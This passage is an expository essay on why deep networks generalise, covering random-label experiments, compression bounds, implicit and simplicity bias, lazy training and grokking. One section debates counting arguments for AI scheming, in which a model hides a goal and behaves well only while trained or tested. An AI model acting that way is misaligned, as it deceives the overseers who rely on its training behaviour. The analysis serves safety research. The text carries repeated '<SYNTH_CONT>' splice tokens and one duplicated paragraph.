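Here H is the class, each σᵢ is a coin toss worth +1 or −1, h(xᵢ) is the output of function h on input xᵢ, also +1 or −1, and E_σ averages over the tosses. If the value is near 0, the class cannot fit random labels, so a good fit to the real labels is informative about performance on new inputs. At a value of 1, the class can fit any labelling of the sample, and the resulting bound on the gap is useless.

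### Networks that fit random labels

Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, ran a test much like the coin tosses on real networks. They gave the CIFAR-10 training images random labels and trained standard networks with unchanged settings. One network with about 1.6 million weights learned all 50,000 random labels, then scored 9.78 per cent on the test set, about what guessing would give. When trained on the true labels, the same network also got every training image right, but it scored 85.75 per cent on the test set. On ImageNet, another network learned 95.2 per cent of more than a million random labels from 1,000 categories.

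The classical measures, VC dimension and Rademacher complexity, do not depend on whether the labels are true. With random labels, the network's generalisation gap was about 90 points. Any valid bound based only on the function class and the inputs must therefore allow for a gap of about 90 points, even when the labels are true and the actual gap is 14.

Zhang and colleagues found that the measures practitioners use to restrain their networks help only a little. Two examples are weight decay, which keeps pulling the weights towards zero, and training on randomly cropped copies of the images. With both, the network scored 89.05 per cent, three points more than with neither.

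Theorists then looked for bounds that also depend on the trained network, for instance on the size of its weights. Nagarajan and Kolter (2019), in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, showed that uniform convergence can fail to explain generalisation even with such bounds. On handwritten digits, the test error of their networks fell as the training set grew, while the published bounds rose. A forum post, *the other paper that killed deep learning theory*, goes through their argument in detail.

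They also built an example in which every bound of this type must fail. Each input has a few coordinates that carry the right answer and many that carry random noise. After one step of gradient descent, a linear classifier's weights line up with the signal but also contain the summed noise of all the training examples. This does no harm on a fresh input, whose noise is almost unrelated to the stored noise. But reversing the sign of all the noise in the training set gives a set that is exactly as probable as the original, and on which the stored noise pushes every answer the wrong way, so the classifier gets the whole set wrong. Uniform convergence requires the error on typical samples to be close to the true error for every classifier in the class. Since this classifier's true error is almost zero and its error on the reversed set is 100 per cent, the bound on the gap between them has to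 be close to 100 per cent.

Uniform convergence fails to explain generalisation even when only the classifiers that gradient descent produces are considered. The example is artificial, but Nagarajan and Kolter found the same effect in a real network trained to tell two concentric spheres apart. *Explaining generalization in deep learning* (2021) acknowledges that uniform convergence may still work when training includes explicit regularisation such as weight decay.

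### Benign overfitting and double descent

A network can fit its training data perfectly, even when some of the labels are wrong or random, and still do well on new inputs. This is called benign overfitting, though Sterkenburg and colleagues prefer "benign interpolation" because "overfitting" already implies bad results. They point out that it sets a minimum for the generalisation gap. If a tenth of all labels are wrong at random, even the best rule disagrees with a tenth of new labels, so a network with no training errors has a gap of at least ten percentage points, however many examples it trains on.

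In double descent, the test error first falls as networks get larger, then rises as they become just large enough to fit all the training data, and then falls again, sometimes below its earlier minimum. Belkin and colleagues made the pattern famous in 2019, although physicists had described it thirty years before.

It also occurs in models much simpler than neural networks. Suppose one fits a linear formula with d coefficients to n noisy measurements. When d equals n, usually only one formula passes through every point, and it may need enormous coefficients to follow the noise. When d is much larger than n, infinitely many formulas fit, and gradient descent starting from zero finds the one with the smallest coefficients. This formula tends to predict better than the one found when d equals n. So the number of weights and the absence of training errors are both bad guides to how a network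 will do on new inputs.

### Compression bounds

One type of bound does give useful figures for large networks. It depends more on how many bits it takes to describe the particular trained network than on the class of networks it came from.

Suppose that, before seeing the data, someone fixes a code in which every possible network has a description, and no description is the beginning of another. A network with a K-bit description gets a weight of 2⁻ᴷ, and with such a code the weights add up to at most 1. Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance that any one network's training error is misleadingly low. The trick is to let that chance be 2⁻ᴷδ for each network, so that networks with short descriptions get most of the allowance. Over all networks the chances add up to at most δ. Solving for the margin gives, with probability at least 1 − δ,

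R(f) ≤ R̂(f) + √[(K ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / 2n]

where R̂(f) is the error on n independent training examples and the loss lies between 0 and 1. This is the countable-hypothesis bound. PAC-Bayes bounds are a more general form (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct"). They apply to a whole spread of networks, and replace K ln 2 by a measure of how far that spread is from one chosen before training. If many nearby settings of the weights work equally well, there is no need to spend bits on saying exactly which one training found.

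With a million training examples and δ = 0.05, a network that compresses to 80,000 bits (ten kilobytes) has a margin of about 17 percentage points. For a network that needs 80 million bits, equivalent to 2.5 million 32-bit weights, the margin is 527 points, which is vacuous because no error rate exceeds 100 per cent. The margin drops below 100 points only when the description takes less than about 2.9 bits per training example.

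Modern networks have many more weights than this allows, so researchers compute the bound from a compressed version of the network. They restrict training to a small number of directions in the space of weights, round the results coarsely, and count the bits needed to store them. In *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, Wilson (2025) cites an upper bound of 16.6 per cent on the CIFAR-10 error of a network with millions of weights.

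Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models*, obtained the first non-vacuous generalisation bounds for language models, covering models with up to nearly a billion weights. The usual loss for predicting the next word has no upper limit, so they capped it by mixing a little uniform guessing into the predictions. Their bounds counted whole documents as examples and required such severe compression that the resulting models wrote poor text. Lotfi, Kuang and Amos (2024), in *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models*, instead counted individual words and word fragments, using mathematics that allows each one to depend on those before it. This gave them many more data points, so milder compression was enough, and they obtained non-vacuous bounds for LLaMA2-70B, a 70-billion-weight model in practical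 use. In 2025 Finzi and colleagues derived bounds that get tighter as models and training data grow together, partly because rounding the weights does less harm to a larger model's predictions.

These bounds all concern how well a model predicts text like its training text. They do not cover whether its answers are true or whether it refuses dangerous requests.

### Wilson's argument and its critics

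Wilson concludes that deep learning never required a new theory of generalisation. In his view, a model class needs to be flexible and have a preference for simple solutions. His main example is a polynomial of degree 150, trained with a penalty on its coefficients that grows steeply with the power of x. The polynomial fits a straight line when the data points lie on one, because the penalty discourages higher powers, but it uses all the powers to pass through every point when the data are pure noise. It can therefore fit random labels and still generalise on orderly data, which suggests that this behaviour is neither unique to neural networks nor particularly puzzling.

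The compression bound also distinguishes true labels from random ones, which the classical measures could not do. To reproduce 50,000 random labels from ten classes, a network has to contain about 166,000 bits of information, since random labels have no shorter description. The formula then gives a margin of 107 points, so the bound is vacuous for this network, as it should be. A network trained on the true labels may compress far enough for the bound to be useful.

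Sterkenburg and colleagues object to appeals to simplicity in general, not only to Wilson's version. The classical theorems link good generalisation to a class of low capacity, and a class can have low capacity even if every function in it is complicated. They argue that no theorem links good generalisation to the simplicity of an individual function, which in any case depends on the language used to describe it. A function with a short description in one language may have a long one in another.

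The compression bound is a theorem about individual networks, and it holds for any code chosen beforehand, even one that gives short descriptions to a few bizarre networks. The bound is tighter for networks with short descriptions in the chosen code, and only a few networks can have them. Real data lead to networks with short descriptions in ordinary codes, an empirical fact that the bound uses but does not explain. Wilson answers that changing the programming language alters the length of the shortest description by at most the length of a translation program, typically a few kilobytes, which is negligible beside terabytes of data. It is not negligible for smaller data sets, and in the example with a million training examples, a five-kilobyte translator would widen the margin from 17 points to 20.

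Zhang and Louis (2025), in the position paper *Many generalization measures for deep learning are fragile*, question whether a tight bound explains anything. They split the compression bounds for image networks into their terms and found that much of the total was the compressed network's training error. This error was large and grew with the number of examples, although the original networks make almost no training errors. The complexity term (before division by n) hardly changed with the size of the training set and was similar for digits and for the harder CIFAR-10 photographs. This evidence suggests that the bounds describe the compression method more than the network people use. Wilson replies that compressed networks often perform nearly as well as the originals, and that the recent bounds for language models avoid such severe compression. The second point is stronger, though even those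 bounds use rounded weights.

The classifier that stored its training noise is also a problem for Wilson's account. It generalises almost perfectly, but it has no short description while it contains the noise of every example, so its compression bound is poor too. Compressibility is therefore sufficient but not necessary for good generalisation. Theories of implicit bias try to explain why training so often finds compressible networks.

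Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Does Compression Imply Generalization?*, propose a newer method that avoids describing the network. They divide the training data into blocks and use the network trained on the earlier blocks to encode the labels of the next. They then add up the bits and subtract the number needed to encode all the labels with the finished network. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, this difference had a correlation of more than 0.9 with the generalisation error. The method needs no separate test set, but each block serves as a test before it becomes training data, which makes the high correlation less surprising.

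### With a test set in hand

The same formula gives a much better bound when applied to a test set. The network is fixed before the test begins, so the bound needs no correction for choosing among networks, and K is zero. With 10,000 test items, the margin is the 1.2 points worked out earlier, and a clean record allows a much smaller one. To get a margin of one point from a million training examples, a network would need a description no longer than 284 bits, about the length of a short line of text.

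A developer thus learns more about the failure rate on fresh draws by holding back one example in a hundred than from any compression bound for a network of realistic size, and needs no theory of the network to do so. Compression bounds are useful where labelled data are too scarce to hold any back, or where the aim is to understand why training works. They cannot extend a test result to a new population, because they make the same sampling assumption as the test.

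### A bound for other distributions

In 2010 Ben-David and colleagues published a bound that does cover a different distribution. Write R_test for the failure rate on the tested distribution and R_new for the rate on the new one. For any function f in a class H,

R_new(f) ≤ R_test(f) + D + λ

An ordinary test estimates the first term. Two functions in H may disagree more often on one distribution than on the other, and D is the largest difference between these two rates for any pair. The original writes D as half of a distance between the distributions. The last term, λ, is the lowest total error, R_test(g) + R_new(g), that any single function g in H achieves.

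On the new distribution, f can fail only where g fails or where f and g disagree. Their rate of disagreement there is at most D higher than on the tested distribution, where they disagree only when at least one of them is wrong. Adding these probabilities proves the bound.

Suppose the class contains only two functions, a cow detector that uses shape and one that uses grass. They agree on every test photograph. If 20 per cent of the photographs in use show a cow on sand, the detectors disagree on those, so D is 0.2. The shape detector is always right, so λ is zero. The bound on error is therefore 20 per cent for both detectors. The grass detector's actual error rate is 20 per cent and the shape detector's is zero, but we can't tell which detector is which from their clean records.

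A clean record makes the first term small but does not measure D or λ. To estimate D, the tester needs inputs from the new distribution but not their labels. One practical method is to train a network to tell these inputs from the original ones, and the better it does, the larger D is. If the class can fit random labels and the two distributions hardly overlap, D will be close to 1 and the bound will be vacuous, because the class contains pairs of functions that agree on one distribution and disagree on the other.

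Estimating λ does require right answers from the new distribution. λ is large when the right answer for the same input differs between the two distributions. If a tenth of the photographs in each population show what the British call chips and the Americans call fries, λ is at least 0.1, because a network that sees only the picture must be wrong about them in one country or the other. A tester who has enough right answers to rule out a large λ can usually measure the new failure rate directly, without the bound.

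### Errors that carry over

Even on the tested distribution, the bounds discussed so far cover only the average error, not which inputs the network gets wrong. In 2020 Nakkiran and Bansal took the CIFAR-10 training set, labelled 30 per cent of the dogs as cats, and trained a network until it fitted every label, including the wrong ones. The network then labelled roughly 30 per cent of the dogs in the test set as cats and treated the other classes normally. Nakkiran and Bansal used the term distributional generalisation to mean that a network's answers on training and test inputs are similar in their whole pattern as well as in their average error. They found similar behaviour in decision trees and other models, and conjectured that it holds for any groups of inputs that the training method can learn to tell apart.

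Dogs make up a tenth of the test set, so these errors add only about three points to the overall failure rate. Anyone who looked at the results class by class would still see them if the test were labelled correctly. But if the people who labelled both sets had called every chihuahua a cat, the network would probably learn to do the same, and the test would count those answers as correct.

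## Implicit bias accounts of generalisation

A network with more weights than training examples can usually fit those examples in infinitely many ways. Some of these fits do well on new inputs and others do no better than guessing, yet training normally finds one that does well. The training objective can't explain this, because all perfect fits score the same on it. The explanation must be implicit bias, the part of the inductive bias that comes from the training procedure and architecture rather than the objective.

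### A core feature and a shortcut

Two weights are enough to show how this works. Suppose each input is a pair of numbers. The first is a core feature, whose sign always matches the right answer. The second is a shortcut, whose sign is reliable only in the training and test data. There are two training examples: (1, 3), labelled +1, and (−1, −3), labelled −1. The model multiplies the two numbers by weights w₁ and w₂ and adds the products, so it fits both examples exactly whenever

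w₁ + 3w₂ = 1

The weights (1, 0) satisfy this and ignore the shortcut. The weights (0, 1/3) also satisfy it, and ignore the core feature.

Gradient descent on the squared error, starting from (0, 0), converges to (0.1, 0.3) rather than to either of these solutions. Both training inputs are multiples of (1, 3), so every gradient is too, and the weights move in that direction until the model fits the data. The shortcut's weight grows three times as fast as the other because the shortcut's values are three times as large.

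On the conflicting input (1, −3), the core feature points to +1 and the shortcut to −1. The model outputs 0.1 − 0.9 = −0.8, so it follows the shortcut. If the scales are swapped, so that the training inputs are (3, 1) and (−3, −1), training returns (0.3, 0.1). The output for the conflicting input (3, −1) is then 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, so this model follows the core feature. Both models would have a perfect record on any number of test inputs whose features agree. If the core feature in the first example were recorded in centimetres instead of metres, training would produce a model that follows the core feature.

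The result also depends on the starting weights and the training procedure. If training starts from (1, 0), the model already fits the training data, so the gradient is zero and the weights don't change. Adam, a popular variant of gradient descent, divides each weight's step by the recent size of its gradients, which here makes both weights grow at the same speed. Starting from (0, 0), Adam reaches (0.25, 0.25), and the trained model gives the first conflicting input a score of −0.5. The shortcut still determines the prediction, but by a smaller margin.

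### Minimum norm and maximum margin

Gradient descent from zero converges to the smallest weights that fit the training data, as measured by the norm, √(w₁² + w₂² + …). This holds for any linear model that can fit its data exactly, including the linear formulas that show double descent, provided that the loss is the squared error and the steps are small enough. Every gradient is a combination of training inputs, so weights that start at zero remain one too. Any other perfect fit differs from this one by a component at right angles to all the training inputs, which leaves the training outputs unchanged but increases the norm. In the example, (0.1, 0.3) has a norm of 0.32, compared with 0.33 for (0, 1/3) and 1 for (1, 0).

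Classifiers more often use the logistic loss, log(1 + e⁻ᵘ), where u is the model's score multiplied by the right label, +1 or −1. This loss never reaches zero, so once every answer is right, gradient descent can keep lowering it by making the weights larger. The weights never settle, but their direction does, and in a linear model the direction alone determines which class an input gets. Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, proved that after t steps the weights are

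w(t) = ŵ log t + ρ(t)

Here ŵ is the weight vector with the smallest norm for which u is at least 1 on every training example, and ρ(t) grows much more slowly than log t. ŵ points in the maximum-margin direction, which puts the boundary between the classes as far as possible from the nearest training input. An example with u = 5 contributes about 150 times as much to the gradient as one with u = 10 whose input has the same norm, so the examples nearest the boundary eventually determine the direction.

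The theorem holds from any starting point, but it requires a linear model, training data that some linear rule classifies without error, small steps, and a loss with an exponential tail, meaning that it falls roughly like e⁻ᵘ when u is large. Nacson, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Convergence of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, extended the result to a wider family of losses and showed that it fails for losses that fall more slowly. In an experiment by Soudry and colleagues, Adam converged to a different direction. The theorem covers networks with several layers only in special cases, for instance when training adjusts a single layer and the units have stopped switching on and off.

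Suppose the two-weight model starts from (1, 0) again, but is trained with the logistic loss. At first it follows the core feature on (1, −3). As training continues, the weights turn towards the direction of (1, 3). Once the score on the training example (1, 3) passes 2.25 (about 90 per cent confidence), the model switches to following the shortcut on (1, −3). It classifies every training example correctly throughout training, so its record does not show the change.

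Soudry and colleagues also showed that the direction continues to converge, very slowly, long after the training loss has become tiny. They trained an image network on CIFAR-10 for 4,000 passes through the data. Between the 400th pass and the last, its error on held-out images fell from 9.1 to 8.9 per cent, but its loss on the same images rose from 0.77 to 1.18, because the growing weights made it more confident in its remaining mistakes. A developer who watched only the held-out loss would have concluded the network was getting worse.

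*On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms* (2022), a survey, combines the theorem with older bounds showing that classifiers with large margins generalise well. This explains why a linear classifier does well on new samples from the same distribution. Maximising the margin does not stop a classifier from relying on shortcuts, however, since the maximum-margin classifier in the two-weight example relies on one.

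### Simple functions and low frequencies

No comparably exact result exists for ordinary deep networks. Much of the research instead concerns simplicity bias, a tendency to learn simple functions when complicated ones would fit the training data equally well.

One possible source of implicit bias is the map from weights to functions. Many settings of the weights compute the same function, and some functions have far more settings than others. Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, studied a small network with seven inputs and one output, each 0 or 1. There are 128 possible combinations of inputs, so there are 2¹²⁸ (about 3 × 10³⁸) possible functions. They drew the weights at random up to ten billion times. Some functions came up repeatedly, though there would be practically no chance of drawing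 any function twice if all were equally likely. The frequent functions were all simple, in the sense that a standard compression method could shorten their lists of outputs.

The reason is easiest to see with computer programs. Suppose that a program consists of 1,000 random bits, and that a certain function needs only the first 20 to have particular values. The other 980 can be anything, so about one random program in a million computes this function. A function that needs 100 particular bits turns up once in 10³⁰ programs. For maps of many kinds, Valle Pérez and colleagues use a bound of the same form,

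P(f) ≤ 2^(−aK(f) + b)

where P(f) is the probability that random weights give function f, K(f) is an estimate of the length of its shortest description, and a and b are constants that depend on the map. The bound only limits how likely complicated functions can be, so the evidence that networks are strongly biased comes from the sampling.

A bias towards simple functions does not guarantee that a network with random weights will compute a simple one, because the number of functions with complexity K grows roughly as 2ᴷ. Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025), in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, found that in a standard network P(f), the probability that random weights produce a given function f, falls at about the same rate, as 2⁻ᴷ. The two effects cancel, so random weights give simple and complicated functions about equally often. They then weakened the bias by drawing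 the initial weights of one type of network from a much wider range. The simplest functions were still about 10²⁵ times as likely as the average one, but this was no longer enough to offset the greater number of complicated functions.

Researchers trained a standard network and one with a wider range of initial weights on 64 of 128 inputs until neither made errors, then tested them on the other 64. The training half was consistent with 2⁶⁴ functions, and a learner that chose among them at random did no better than guessing on the test. The network with the wider range did much worse than the standard one when the right answers followed a simple rule, and both did badly when the rule was very complicated. Widening the initial range also hurt performance on handwritten digits and CIFAR-10.

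This is better evidence than a correlation between simplicity and good results, because the experimenters changed the bias and the results changed with it. The bias probably accounts for most of the difference, since Mingard and colleagues closely predicted how complicated the trained networks' functions would be from the random sampling and the data alone. However, a wider initial range could also affect how training proceeds. A bias towards short descriptions would also explain why compression bounds work as well as they do.

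Another way to measure simplicity is by frequency. A low-frequency function changes slowly as its input changes, and a high-frequency one goes up and down rapidly. Rahaman, Baratin and colleagues (2018), in *On the Spectral Bias of Neural Networks*, trained a six-layer network to reproduce a sum of ten sine waves. It fitted the slow waves first, even when the fast ones were up to ten times as large. They also added a rapid ripple to the labels of handwritten digits. The error on clean held-out labels reached its minimum early in training and then rose as the network began to fit the ripple. *The Convergence Rate of Neural Networks for Learned Functions of Different Frequencies* (2019) derives that, for certain shallow networks, training time grows with the square of the frequency, so a wave ten times as fast takes a hundred times as long to learn.

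However, networks that perform better can be simpler in some respects and more complex in others. Fridovich-Keil, Gontijo-Lopes and Roelofs (2021) found in *Spectral Bias in Practice* that changes to training which raised accuracy on CIFAR-10 tended to produce functions with lower frequencies near the examples of each class but higher frequencies overall.

### When the simplest rule is the wrong one

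Simplicity bias helps a network find a rule in its data, but the simplest rule that works on the training data may be a shortcut. Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, built data sets with several features of known complexity. In one, every image was a handwritten digit and a CIFAR-10 photograph, one above the other. A zero always came with a car and a one with a truck, so either half was enough to tell the two classes apart.

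"The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks" describes networks trained on images that joined a handwritten digit to a photograph of a car or truck, where either half was enough to predict the label. Shuffling the digits among the test images reduced a network's accuracy to chance, while shuffling the photographs did not change it. The network had learned nothing usable about cars and trucks, though it would have scored perfectly on an ordinary test. Combining several networks didn't help, and neither did adversarial training, which trains a network on inputs slightly altered to fool it. Agreement between separately trained networks is therefore weak evidence that they use the right feature, since they may all have learned the same shortcut.

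This result also limits what one can conclude from the maximum-margin theorem. A boundary that used both halves of the image would have had a larger margin, so if these networks had behaved like the theorem's linear models, they would have used both.

In another data set, the simple feature was noisy and allowed at most 95 per cent accuracy, while each of the complicated features allowed 100 per cent. The networks still relied only on the simple one. Here simplicity bias harmed performance on new samples from the same distribution, which a test would have revealed. The data were artificial, and Shah and colleagues only conjecture that such extreme behaviour is common elsewhere. *Simplicity Bias Leads to Amplified Performance Disparities* (2022) describes a milder problem that can occur without an obvious shortcut. Even when all groups are equally common in the training data, a network can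 do worse on the groups that are harder for it to learn.

Whether simplicity bias is desirable depends on the task. *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks* (2025) cites experiments in which Teney and colleagues strengthened the bias and improved performance on images, but argues that its role differs between kinds of image task. *A too-good-to-be-true prior to reduce shortcut reliance* argues more generally that if engineers have failed to solve a problem for decades, a very simple solution to it probably relies on an accidental pattern in the data. It therefore proposes training a deliberately small network first. If that network does well on a supposedly hard task, the data probably contain a shortcut.

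### Straight lines beyond the data

Architecture also affects what a network does far from its training data. Many networks use rectified linear units, or ReLUs, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. A network of ReLUs computes a function made of straight pieces. It can approximate a curve by joining many short pieces, but beyond the last join it continues in a straight line.

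Suppose such a network has learned to square numbers between −3 and 3. Near 3 the curve has a slope of about 6, so at 10 the network's output will be roughly 9 + 6 × 7 = 51 instead of 100. More examples between −3 and 3 improve the fit there but not at 10. *Exactness at Inference* (Rocha, Dutra and colleagues, 2026) measured the improvement within the range, using networks of twelve units. Going from 5 training points to 150 cut the error there by a factor of about eight. The number of joins in use rose only from 10 to 12, and the extra data mainly improved their placement.

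In 2021 Xu and colleagues proved that ReLU networks trained by gradient descent approach straight lines in every direction away from the origin. They therefore can't extrapolate most curved functions, though they can extrapolate linear ones if the training data are varied enough. The proof uses an approximation to training that is accurate for very wide networks. It doesn't cover other kinds of unit, but Rocha and colleagues found similar divergence in a network with smoother units.

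They conclude that a model generalises beyond its training distribution only if it computes something with the same structure as the process that generated the data. This is plausible for exact numerical answers. A classifier needs much less, because its score can be far from any true value and still fall on the right side of the boundary. But straight-line extrapolation makes a classifier's confidence untrustworthy. The two-weight model that scores −0.8 on (1, −3) scores −80 on (100, −300). Both classifications are wrong, and the model's confidence is practically 100% on the second input, which is further from its training data.

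### Gradient descent or volume

One main view of where the bias comes from is that gradient descent steers the weights towards solutions that generalise. The other is that those solutions take up most of the volume of weight settings that fit the data, so almost any method of fitting the data would find one.

Valle Pérez and colleagues argue that volume explains generalisation. They point out that replacing small random batches with the whole training set at every step changes the error by a few percentage points at most. In 2022 Geiping and colleagues confirmed that, with explicit regularisation added, a network trained on CIFAR-10 without random batches could match one trained with them. Random batches are therefore not essential to generalisation, but gradient descent still might be. *Loss Landscapes Are All You Need* (Chiang and colleagues, 2023) tested methods that don't use gradients.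 One method drew weights at random until a network fitted the training data, and the resulting networks generalised about as well as those trained by gradient descent. This is practical only for very small training sets, because if a random network had an even chance of getting each two-way label right, only about one draw in a million would fit 20 labels.

The two views give identical predictions in the two-weight example. If we draw both weights from a standard normal distribution and keep only the draws that fit the training examples almost exactly, about a third of those we keep follow the core feature on (1, −3), and the rest follow the shortcut. Gradient descent on the squared error, started from random draws from the same normal distribution, removes only the part of each starting point that conflicts with the data. The final weights therefore have the same distribution as the draws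 we kept.

For deep networks the match is only approximate. Mingard and colleagues argue that volume explains why large networks generalise at all, and that the training procedure helps to explain why some generalise better than others. They think biases of the training procedure probably account for much of the recent progress in models such as GPT-4. The experiments on volume mostly compare average error on newly drawn inputs, but two training procedures can produce networks that have the same average error and still behave differently on conflicting inputs.

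### Counting arguments about hidden goals

Writers on AI safety have drawn opposite conclusions from these ideas. They disagree about whether an AI system that behaved well throughout training might be a schemer, a system with a hidden goal that behaves well only because this will help it to pursue that goal later. In his 2023 report *Scheming AIs*, Joe Carlsmith considers an argument that runs roughly as follows:

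1. A system that isn't a schemer needs fairly specific goals to get high reward in training.
2. A schemer can have almost any long-term goal and still get high reward, because good behaviour in training serves that goal.
3. There are therefore more possible schemers than non-schemers among the systems that get high reward.
4. Other things being equal, training will probably produce a schemer.

Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, reply with a parody that leads to the false prediction that networks will almost never generalise. A network that generalises has to compute a fairly specific function, while one that only memorises its training data can give any output on other inputs. More memorisers are therefore possible, and under the parody's reasoning training should nearly always produce one. But a network trained on 992 of the 100 million possible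 four-digit addition problems learned to add correctly in general, even though almost every function that fits those 992 answers is wrong about most of the others.

The parody shows that the step from 3 to 4 is invalid. That step treats all the possibilities as equally likely, which was true for the learner that chose at random among 2⁶⁴ functions and did no better than guessing, but trained networks are nothing like that learner. Belrose and Pope add that the result of the counting depends on how the possibilities are divided up. If the only possibilities were "it happens" and "it doesn't", any event would have a probability of one half.

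One answer is that networks generalise only because researchers spent years finding ways to prevent memorisation, and that nobody has yet done the same for scheming. The network that Zhang and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10 counts against the first claim, since it generalised well without weight decay or randomly cropped images. But researchers had also chosen its architecture and training procedure because they worked.

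Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, gave a stronger answer, which was to count settings of the weights instead of functions. Many more settings produce simple functions than complex ones, so this count correctly predicts that networks generalise. Whether it also favours schemers depends on how simple schemers are to specify. In the comments on *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, one defender of the argument compares the phrases "the goal is" and "the goal is helpfulness". The first is shorter and lets whatever is stored next in the computer's memory serve as the goal, so it leaves more bits free than a specification that requires a particular goal.

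A critic in the same discussion objects that the conclusion now depends entirely on the weights given to the possibilities, not on how many there are. If a biased coin lands heads 600 times in 1,000, nearly all possible guesses about its probability of heads are wrong, but one can still be confident that it is close to 0.6. Besides a goal, a scheming system needs the ability to plan far ahead and work out when good behaviour will serve that goal, which takes extra description and computation. The defender accepts this, but expects any very capable system to have such abilities anyway. If so, only the choice of goal remains to be specified, and the argument from free bits has some force. But simplicity bias counts against scheming if it requires abilities the system would otherwise lack.

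Belrose and Pope argue that a network is unlikely to have a separate place for a goal. In their view, a goal is a way of describing patterns in behaviour, and training shapes the behaviour directly. They also argue that scheming would require a network to change its behaviour greatly in response to subtle cues, and that networks learn such high-frequency functions last. They put the probability that scheming arises spontaneously at perhaps 0.1 per cent or less.

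The argument from frequency is weak because the experiments behind it mostly measured how fast the output changes with the raw input. A language model has to respond to small changes in a text, such as the addition of the word "not". If the model already represents whether a conversation looks like a test, a change in behaviour could be a simple function of that feature.

Carlsmith puts more weight on a vaguer version of the counting argument. In this version, there seem to be many ways for a system to end up as a schemer, so one should take scheming seriously unless there is a specific reason to rule it out. *counting arguments in ai safety*, a forum post from 2026, gives counting arguments a similar general form, which applies only if there is no strong reason to expect the rarer outcome. Belrose and Pope think that their parody also defeats Carlsmith's vaguer version, because memorisation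 once seemed likely for the same reason. However, researchers could dismiss memorisation because a memoriser fails on held-out examples. A schemer would pass that test, so networks' success on it does not show that schemers are rare.

Another example from the comments is *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, in which Langosco and colleagues trained a program to play a video game where the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. The program learned to go right instead of looking for the coin. Placing the coin at random in a couple of per cent of the training levels was enough to correct this. The program had evidently not picked its rule at random from the vast number that fitted, since most of those would have survived so small a change in the data. The two-weight model is just as easy to correct, because adding the single example (1, −3) with the label +1 leaves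 (1, 0) as the only perfect fit. Both repairs work because the unwanted rule gives a wrong answer on the added examples. They would not correct a schemer that recognised those examples as part of its training, because it would answer them correctly.

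## Feature-learning accounts of generalisation

In the cow and camel example, one network used the animal's shape and the other used the ground. A deep network can also represent both features separately in its inner layers and give each a weight in its last layer. How a deep network labels a cow on a beach depends on which features it has learned and how much its output relies on each.

### Lazy and rich training

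A network can fit its data without learning new features. If training moves the weights only slightly from their starting values w₀, the output on an input x is close to

f(w, x) ≈ f(w₀, x) + ∇f(w₀, x) · (w − w₀)

Here ∇f(w₀, x) contains the slope of the output with respect to each weight, measured before training. In the lazy regime, these slopes differ between inputs but do not change during training, so they act as fixed features, and training only determines how to combine them. In the rich regime, the weights move far enough to change the slopes, and the network learns features it did not start with.

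Multiplying the slopes of two inputs and adding up the products gives a measure of their similarity,

K(x, x′) = ∇f(w₀, x) · ∇f(w₀, x′)

which Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler (2018), in *Neural Tangent Kernel*, named the neural tangent kernel. When lazy training corrects the answer to x′, the answer to x moves in proportion to K(x, x′). If the starting weights make a cow on a beach more similar to the camels than to the other cows, lazy training can't change that.

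Jacot and colleagues proved that K stays constant during training in the limit of infinitely wide layers. With so many weights, each needs to change only slightly. *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming* (Chizat, Oyallon and Bach, 2018) showed that such lazy training doesn't require a wide network. If a model's output starts at zero and is multiplied by a large factor α, the weights need to move only about 1/α as far. Large starting weights have a similar effect. Even the effect of width depends on scale. In a two-layer network with m units, dividing the summed output by √m makes training lazy as m grows, while dividing it by m lets the features keep changing.

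The two-weight model shows the difference if each weight is written as a difference of two squares, wᵢ = uᵢ² − vᵢ², and all four numbers start at the same value s, so that the output starts at zero. The training examples are still (1, 3), labelled +1, and (−1, −3), labelled −1. With s = 10, the four numbers move by less than 0.1 per cent, and gradient descent in small steps reaches the weights (0.1, 0.3), just as it did for the linear model. With s = 0.01, it reaches about (0.001, 0.333). The slope for each uᵢ is proportional to uᵢ itself, so uᵢ grows faster as it gets larger. The second weight grows faster from the start and eventually produces nearly all of the output. Rich training therefore concentrates the model on one feature, which here is the shortcut. On the conflicting input (1, −3), the lazy model (s = 10) outputs −0.8 and the rich model (s = 0.01) outputs −1.0.

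On real images, rich training usually gives better results. Chizat and colleagues trained wide networks on CIFAR-10 in both regimes. A ResNet, a standard design for image networks, got 91.0 per cent of test images right with ordinary training and 56.7 per cent with lazy training. This comparison exaggerates the benefit of learning features, because the lazy network fitted only 55 per cent of its training images, so much of its test error came from failing to fit the data. Other researchers reached 77.4 per cent with a specially designed lazy network. Chizat and colleagues conclude that lazy training probably doesn't explain the success of neural networks on hard tasks.

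### Grokking

In some small networks, one regime follows the other. Power, Burda and colleagues (2022), in *Grokking*, trained a network on half of the table for division modulo 97, with each number presented as an unrelated symbol. It answered nearly all the training questions correctly within 1,000 steps. On the other half, it showed little sign of generalising until about 100,000 steps and approached perfect accuracy only after nearly a million. They called this delayed generalisation grokking. Networks trained on another rule, x³ + xy² + y (modulo 97), never generalised within the allotted steps, even with 95 per cent of the table as training data.

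Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out what one such network had learned. They trained a small transformer, the type of network behind current language models, on addition modulo 113, which works like a clock with 113 hours, so 100 + 20 gives 7. They used 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers for training.

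The trained network converts each number a into an angle, 2πka/113, and represents it by its sine and cosine. It then combines the values for a and b using the identity

cos(θ + φ) = cos θ cos φ − sin θ sin φ

and the matching one for the sine, which together give the angle for a + b. Each possible answer c gets a score proportional to

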